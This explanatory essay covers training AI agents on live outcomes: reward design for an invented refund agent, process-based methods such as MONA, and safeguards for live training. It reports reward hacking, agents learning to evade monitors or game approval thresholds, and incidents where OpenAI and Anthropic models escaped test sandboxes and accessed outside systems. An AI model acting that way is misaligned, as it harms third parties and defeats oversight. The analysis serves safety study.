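The experiment also shows a limit on gaming. An all-out price war would have deterred the undercutting rival and earned more, but no language model learned this on its own. The agents tried it only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses, too rarely for GRPO to reinforce it. When Tran and Yu forced some price wars into the training data, the agents learned them. An exploit that an agent almost never tries is therefore unlikely to be reinforced, but a more inventive agent, or one given a different prompt, could try it often enough to learn it.

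### Valid claims and the sixty-day reward

In the invented shop, the refund agent's sixty-day cost is also a real and accurately measured outcome. Suppose it is the only reward, and the agent is trained on requests from customers whose kettles failed on day 20, well within the 30-day limit, so they are entitled to refunds. A refund costs the shop $22 after later orders, as before. A refusal costs $55 if the customer disputes the charge, but only 30% do, so the average is $16.50. Refusing is $5.50 cheaper on average, so training teaches the agent to refuse.

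Suppose these customers also have a delivery membership that comes up for renewal in month six, and that each renewal is worth $60 in profit. Of the customers who got a refund, 80% renew, compared with 30% of those the agent refused.

| Average per customer | Refund | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Result in the first sixty days | −$22.00 | −$16.50 |
| Profit from renewals in month six | $48.00 | $18.00 |
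| Total | $26.00 | $1.50 |

The agent's policy loses the shop $24.50 per claim while its reward improves, because the reward is measured before the largest consequence arrives. Every figure in the reward is correct, and the agent hasn't deceived anyone or exploited a bug. The sandbox from the first section would have trained the agent better here, because its check requires the refund owed under the rules.

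Waiting six months for each reward would be too slow. The shop could instead predict renewals from the first sixty days, much as Zhu and colleagues predicted whether Ash's users would return. But the agent could then learn to raise the predicted renewals without raising actual renewals.

Even a perfect measure of lifetime profit would not show whether customers got the refunds they were owed. If renewals were worth only $5, refusing valid claims would be more profitable even in the long run. To protect customers, the shop has to check whether the agent followed the rules, regardless of how much the decision earned.

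### Rewarding the result or the steps

That kind of check rewards the process. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun (2022) argue for building AI systems out of steps that people can understand, and supervising those steps directly instead of optimising the whole system for a final result. This works even where outcomes are unavailable, as with forecasts about the next decade. It is also safer, because a powerful system trained to take good steps has less to gain from manipulating a measure of results than one trained on that measure.

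Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned a related idea into a training method in *MONA*, which stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent gets credit for an action's immediate reward and for the rewards that follow it:

$$\text{credit}_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

MONA removes the later rewards and adds an overseer's approval $A_t$ of the current action:

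$$\text{credit}_t = r_t + A_t$$

The overseer can approve an action because it seems likely to help later. But the agent gets no credit for later rewards that its action leads to, so training doesn't reinforce early moves that set up a hack.

In one MONA experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded for passing its own tests. Ordinary training encouraged it to write tests that were easy to pass. With MONA, the tests needed an overseer's approval on their own merits, which removed this incentive. The method doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step, and it loses good long-term strategies that the overseer fails to recognise.

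Under MONA, a reviewer would approve or reject the refund agent's refusal when the agent makes it, and the agent would get no reward for sixty days of savings. A reviewer who knows the 30-day rule would reject the refusal of a valid claim.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) take a middle position, keeping human-style ratings but delaying them until the rater has seen what followed. For example, a shopping assistant might falsely assure a customer that a television has a feature they need. The customer is pleased at the end of the chat and disappointed after the purchase, so the false assurance is rewarded only if the rating is collected straight after the chat. Because waiting for real consequences is slow, the team had a language model simulate them. Training on this simulated hindsight served users better than training on immediate ratings, including in a study with people. Like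 any simulation, though, this one can leave out consequences that matter, and hindsight doesn't help if the simulated customer never finds out about the missing feature.

The usual objection to rewarding process is that an approved process inherits the approver's mistakes. Silver and Sutton's argument about human prejudgement applies to a reviewer who rejects a better but unfamiliar method. An agent can also game the approver. Because people can't read every step of an answer, developers often use a process reward model to score each one. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that such models are often good at choosing among finished answers or guiding a search. In live reinforcement learning, however, rewards for the final result can work better, and process reward models may suffer from severe reward hacking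 because their scores are noisier.

This doesn't refute Stuhlmüller and Byun, since a weak automatic judge is a poor substitute for careful human supervision. But if approval replaces outcomes as the reward, training depends on the quality of the approver. The two can also be combined. In Trade-R1, fabrication grew when profit was the only reward, and checking the model's reasoning stopped it, though a judging model again did the checking.

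Advocates of process-based rewards would have to show that reviewers can recognise a harmful step before its consequences appear, and can still do so after training has pushed the agent towards whatever those reviewers approve of. They would need to test the agent with new reviewers who have more time and information than the original ones. They would also have to show that the agent's real-world results are good enough to justify the review.

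Advocates of training on real-world outcomes would have to show that a policy trained hard on an early result also does well on later results that were not in the reward. For the refund agent, this means checking month-six renewals after training on sixty-day costs. They would also have to count harms that the accounts don't record, such as refusing valid claims. A high correlation between early and late results in old data wouldn't be enough, because that data comes from staff who weren't trying to minimise sixty-day costs.

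## Limiting the damage of learning on live systems

An agent that trains on live outcomes learns partly from its mistakes, and real people suffer the consequences. It also needs many attempts. *Best practices for multi-turn reinforcement learning in Amazon SageMaker AI* (2026), Amazon's guide to its machine-learning service, gives the example of an update based on 128 tasks with eight attempts at each. That makes 1,024 attempts, each with several tool calls. A training run of 500 such updates would take 512,000 attempts. If 1% of them included a harmful action, such as deleting the wrong record, the agent would do harm about 5,120 times.

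The 500 updates and the 1% are assumptions, and a constant rate is probably pessimistic, because the agent should learn to avoid any harm that its reward counts. Even if the rate fell steadily to zero during the run, the agent would cause about 2,560 harms. It would also learn about rare harms slowly, because at a rate of 1%, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts contain a harmful one for GRPO to compare with harmless ones.

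Amazon recommends training agents in a sandbox. It warns that an agent learning by trial and error on live systems will issue refunds, delete records and start processes that nobody intended. Live data also changes from one run to the next, so two identical rollouts can get different scores.

A developer may still want to train on live outcomes, for example because simulated customers are too polite. Several safeguards can limit the damage, but most also change what the agent learns.

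### Proposals and small releases

The safest first step is to have the agent propose actions that nobody carries out. The refund agent reads real requests and writes down what it would do, while the shop's staff handle the requests as before. The shop can then compare the agent's proposals with its staff's decisions without risk to customers.

However, these records have the same limit as the shop's old logs. A proposal has a known outcome only when the staff made the same decision, which probably happens most often in routine cases.

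Tasks with several steps are harder still. If the agent proposes to cancel an order and nobody cancels it, the agent can't see what would have happened next. The developer can let the agent read real records and write its changes to a temporary copy, which Amazon recommends deleting after each attempt. But a simulator then has to supply the customer's reaction to those changes, which brings back the sim-to-real gap.

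The developer can next let the agent act on a small share of requests, and increase the share if nothing goes wrong. With a harm rate of 1%, a first stage of 1,024 requests would harm about ten customers, and the shop could stop there. Rare disasters are harder to catch, because if the agent does something disastrous once in 10,000 requests, there is about a 90% chance that the first 1,024 include none.

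As a rule of thumb, $n$ attempts without harm rule out only harm rates above $3/n$, with 95% confidence. The shop would need to handle about 30,000 requests without harm to rule out a disaster rate above one in 10,000. Strictly, it would have to restart the count after every update, because new weights make a new policy. Cursor may have enough users to do this between versions of Composer, which are five hours apart, but few shops would have enough.

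A small release also makes the training signal noisier, since each update averages fewer outcomes. If the shop starts with its most patient regulars, the agent learns from customers who are unlike the rest. Choosing customers at random avoids this bias and lets the shop compare the agent fairly with its staff.

### Caps and reversible actions

A spending cap limits how much the agent can lose, but it also keeps large losses out of the training data. The insurance seller from the trading example earned $1 on 95 days out of 100 and lost $30 on the other five, for an average loss of 55 cents a day. Suppose the developer closes its position whenever it has lost $10. The average result becomes

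$$0.95 \times 1 - 0.05 \times 10 = +0.45 \text{ dollars a day}$$

The agent now learns that selling is profitable, which is true as long as the cap stays in place. This lesson becomes dangerous if the developer later removes the cap because the agent has done well.

A developer can cap a trading agent's losses by closing its position. If prices remain visible afterward, the developer can calculate what the agent would have lost without the cap and use that figure as the reward. A shop that caps an agent's refunds at $100 can't do this because it has no record of how customers respond to a refund of $1,500. It could add simulated cases with large refunds, where mistakes cost no money.

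A limit on the number of steps has a similar effect. Amazon warns that when a model's reply hits a length limit, the model learns from an unfinished attempt and doesn't receive the reward it would have earned by finishing. Amazon suggests raising the limit if more than 5% of rollouts reach it.

Developers can also restrict the agent to actions that someone can undo. The shop might hold each payment for an hour, or move deleted records to a folder where staff can recover them. But if an employee cancels a mistaken $400 payment in time, the shop's books show no loss, so the agent gets no penalty unless the developer records one for the cancellation. In a code editor, the developer can treat a programmer's undo as evidence that the edit was bad. Some effects can't be fully undone, since a customer may still remember a refusal after the shop reverses it.

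### Approval and monitoring

A person can approve any action above a threshold, such as a refund of more than $200. This prevents some of the worst mistakes, but the reward for a rejected action needs care. Suppose that large refunds are right half of the time, and that a right one gains the shop $10 while a wrong one loses it $20. The agent should avoid them, because they lose $5 on average. Now suppose a reviewer approves all the right ones, stops nine out of ten wrong ones, and the developer scores a rejected proposal as zero. The average reward is then

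$$0.5 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 20 = +4 \text{ dollars}$$

Training therefore encourages the agent to propose large refunds and leave the reviewer to find the bad ones. The developer can prevent this by giving rejected proposals a negative reward, but the agent then learns the reviewer's opinion of an action instead of its outcome. The agent may also learn to stay below the threshold, for example by splitting a $300 refund into two payments of $150, unless the threshold applies to each customer's total.

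Human reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an automated system that checks training environments for flaws. Reviewers sometimes dismissed its warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

Software can monitor far more actions than people can, but it requires extra computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

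Anthropic built a monitor for its tests that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. In training, ending the task would deprive the model of any reward for finishing, so the model could learn to avoid detection. Discarding the blocked attempts would remove this incentive, but it would also remove the penalty for trying to escape. Composer learned to make broken tool calls because discarding attempts removed the penalty in the same way. Anthropic says it modified the version of the monitor it uses in training to avoid rewarding evasion.

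The better choice probably depends on how easily the agent can hide what it is doing. A reviewer can see a payment whatever the agent writes about it, so penalising a bad payment is fairly safe. Penalising suspicious reasoning is riskier, because the model may learn to stop writing it down. Anthropic tries not to train on its models' written reasoning for this reason, although it found that it had done so by accident in a fraction of its runs.

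### Tests before each release

Before releasing a new version to users, the developer can check that it hasn't got worse at a fixed set of tasks, as Cursor does. These tests don't change the reward for any attempt, but they determine which versions collect new data.

A test is most useful if it doesn't share the reward's mistakes. In one of Amazon's training runs, the reward accepted a looser answer format than the benchmark did. The model learned to leave out a tag that the benchmark required, so its reward rose while its benchmark score fell. A test that scored answers with the reward's code would have missed the problem.

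Frequent releases also make it more likely that a harmful version will pass testing. A developer that produces a version every five hours tests about 1,750 a year. If one version in fifty is harmful and the tests catch 95% of those, about two harmful versions a year reach users.

When a version of a model fails, the developer can go back to an earlier one. In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had started to write notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that didn't mention one, and to add excessive caveats to gain a reward meant for honesty. A rollback wastes computing time and some work if the training was simulated, but if the agent was learning on a live system, restoring the old weights doesn't bring back any records it deleted.

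### Learning from logs

A developer can avoid new harm altogether by learning from a log of past decisions. The difficulty is that the old policy made those decisions, and the new one would make different ones. The inverse-propensity estimator corrects for this by weighting each logged outcome:

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid x_i)}\, r_i$$

Here $x_i$ is a logged request, $a_i$ is the action the shop took and $r_i$ is the outcome. The old policy $\mu$ took that action with probability $\mu(a_i \mid x_i)$, known as its propensity, and the new policy $\pi$ would take it with probability $\pi(a_i \mid x_i)$. An action counts for more when the new policy is more likely to take it than the old policy was.

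Suppose the shop used to grant 5% of late refund requests, chosen at random, and the new agent would grant 50%. Each logged refund gets a weight of $0.5/0.05 = 10$, and each refusal gets $0.5/0.95$, or about 0.53. In a log of 1,000 requests, the 50 refunds cost the shop $22 each on average, and the 950 refusals cost $33 each. The estimate for the new agent is

$$\frac{50 \times 10 \times (-22) + 950 \times 0.526 \times (-33)}{1{,}000} \approx -27.5 \text{ dollars per request}$$

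This is what the shop would expect from refunding half the requests at $22 and refusing the other half at $33. The method is right on average because an action's frequency in the log is proportional to $\mu$, and dividing by $\mu$ cancels that factor.

The estimate is noisier than one from 1,000 new requests because half of its weight comes from only 50 customers. A standard measure of this loss of precision is the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, where $w_i$ is the weight of request $i$. Here it is about 190.

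The method also needs the old policy to have taken every relevant action at least occasionally. If the shop never granted a late refund, the log contains no outcomes of late refunds to reweight. If staff based their choices on something the log doesn't record, such as a customer's angry tone, that also biases the estimate, as it would bias a simulator fitted to the log. Choosing actions at random with known probabilities solves both problems, but it means experimenting on customers.

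The estimator becomes unreliable for long text because the weight is the product of one ratio per token. The same product makes old rollouts hard to reuse in training. If every token in a 200-token reply has a ratio of 1.02, the weight is $1.02^{200}$, or about 52, while a ratio of 0.98 gives about 0.018.

Real ratios vary from token to token and partly cancel out. If their logarithms vary independently in a bell curve with a standard deviation of $s$, the effective sample size is about $n e^{-200 s^2}$ for replies of this length. For a log of 1,000 replies, this gives:

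| Typical change per token ($s$) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 2% | 923 |
| 10% | 135 |
| 20% | 0.3 |

The method is therefore useful only for judging a model that behaves much like the old one. Developers often cap large weights, which reduces the noise but biases the estimate towards the old policy. The shop could instead ignore the wording and treat each conversation as a single choice between refund and refusal. This brings the largest weight back down to 10, but it assumes that how politely the agent refuses doesn't affect the outcome.

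### Test environments that were not sealed

A sandbox protects outsiders only if the agent can't reach them from inside it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of their test environment. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and of four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's technical report, says the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

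Later that month, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and it afterwards found a fourth. A misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet, so the models didn't have to break out. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that Google and Meta have acknowledged similar incidents.

If a sandbox leaks, the agent can affect live systems without anyone having planned for it. No spending cap or human approval limits those effects, and the developer may not know they are happening. The agent may also take more risks than it would in a planned release, because its instructions describe the setting as a simulation.

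Anthropic's incidents support this concern. The prompts falsely stated that the models had no internet access. Anthropic later concluded that the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and that they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. It now asks its outside testers to replace "You do not have internet access" with "You should not access the internet", an instruction that still applies if the sandbox fails to block access.

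Large training runs make even rare leaks likely. If one attempt in 100,000 reaches the outside world, a run of 512,000 attempts has a 99% chance of at least one leak. A leak in training can also do more lasting damage than one in a test, because if the agent finds a shortcut to its reward outside the sandbox, the next update makes it more likely to look for one again.

Flaws inside a sandbox may matter too. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which cheating could earn a reward. In later simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack outside systems, more so than the same model before this training or several of Anthropic's public models. Training only on flawed environments is an extreme case, so the experiment shows that such training can produce this behavior but doesn't establish what caused the real incidents. Anthropic suspects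 that flawed environments contributed to the incidents, but its later assessment found no single root cause for the biased reasoning.

### The pauses in training

After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its research systems. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

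In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI then paused training again. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training of its most capable models resumed on 1 October without internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, calls the new arrangement "an offline world".

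Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By 31 August it had resumed most of this training, but some environments still needed a manual review or a better monitor. In April, before it knew about any of the incidents, it had frozen changes to its training environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks.

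Most public information about these safeguards comes from the companies themselves. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

OpenAI also turned the July incident into a test in which models can attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of cases, and its successor Astra never did. This is encouraging, but a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic is similarly cautious about its simulated re-creations of its own incidents.

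Cutting off internet access during training protects outsiders but somewhat weakens the training signal. FutureWorld's forecasting agents had to run a live web search for every question, and an agent trained offline can't practise that. Its developer can give it stored pages instead, as other forecasting researchers did, but this reintroduces a possible sim-to-real gap because the stored pages may not resemble the real web.

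### Who bears the losses

The developer chooses how much risk to take, but much of the harm falls on other people. In the invented shop, the agent learned to refuse valid refund claims because a refusal cost the shop only $16.50 on average. The 70% of customers who didn't dispute the charge each lost $40, an average of $28 per refusal. The shop's books don't record this loss, so the agent's reward doesn't include it unless the shop adds it.

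Customers may not know that they are part of the training. Jackson and colleagues describe how Cursor trains Composer on its users' reactions, but they don't discuss consent. Cursor's terms or settings may cover it, though a user who accepts them may still not know that the model changes several times a day or that deleting an edit helps train it.

At modest cost, a shop can tell customers that an agent in training is handling their request, offer them a person instead, and repay anyone the agent treats wrongly. These measures will change the training data somewhat. If cautious customers choose the person, the agent isn't trained on their requests and may serve them badly once the shop stops offering a choice. The shop can measure this problem by comparing the requests of customers who choose the agent with those of customers who choose a person, which seems better than avoiding the problem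 by not giving customers a choice.

Safeguards can also shift work to users. OpenAI warns that its monitoring of Astra may sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks, and that people using ChatGPT may have to review a paused action before the model continues. This is reasonable for users who understand the action, but many won't be able to judge whether a command is safe.

Third parties affected by an agent's actions have no way to consent or opt out. Hugging Face reported the July intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI came forward five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. By late October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Tom's Guide reports that some of those agents had altered public web pages that later needed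 cleaning up. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026) reports that US government websites were also affected.

A company can only notify people about incidents it has found. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar noted that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The fourth incident was even earlier. It took place in January 2026 and Anthropic found it in August, so for about seven months the company could not have told the people affected that an AI model had been in their systems.
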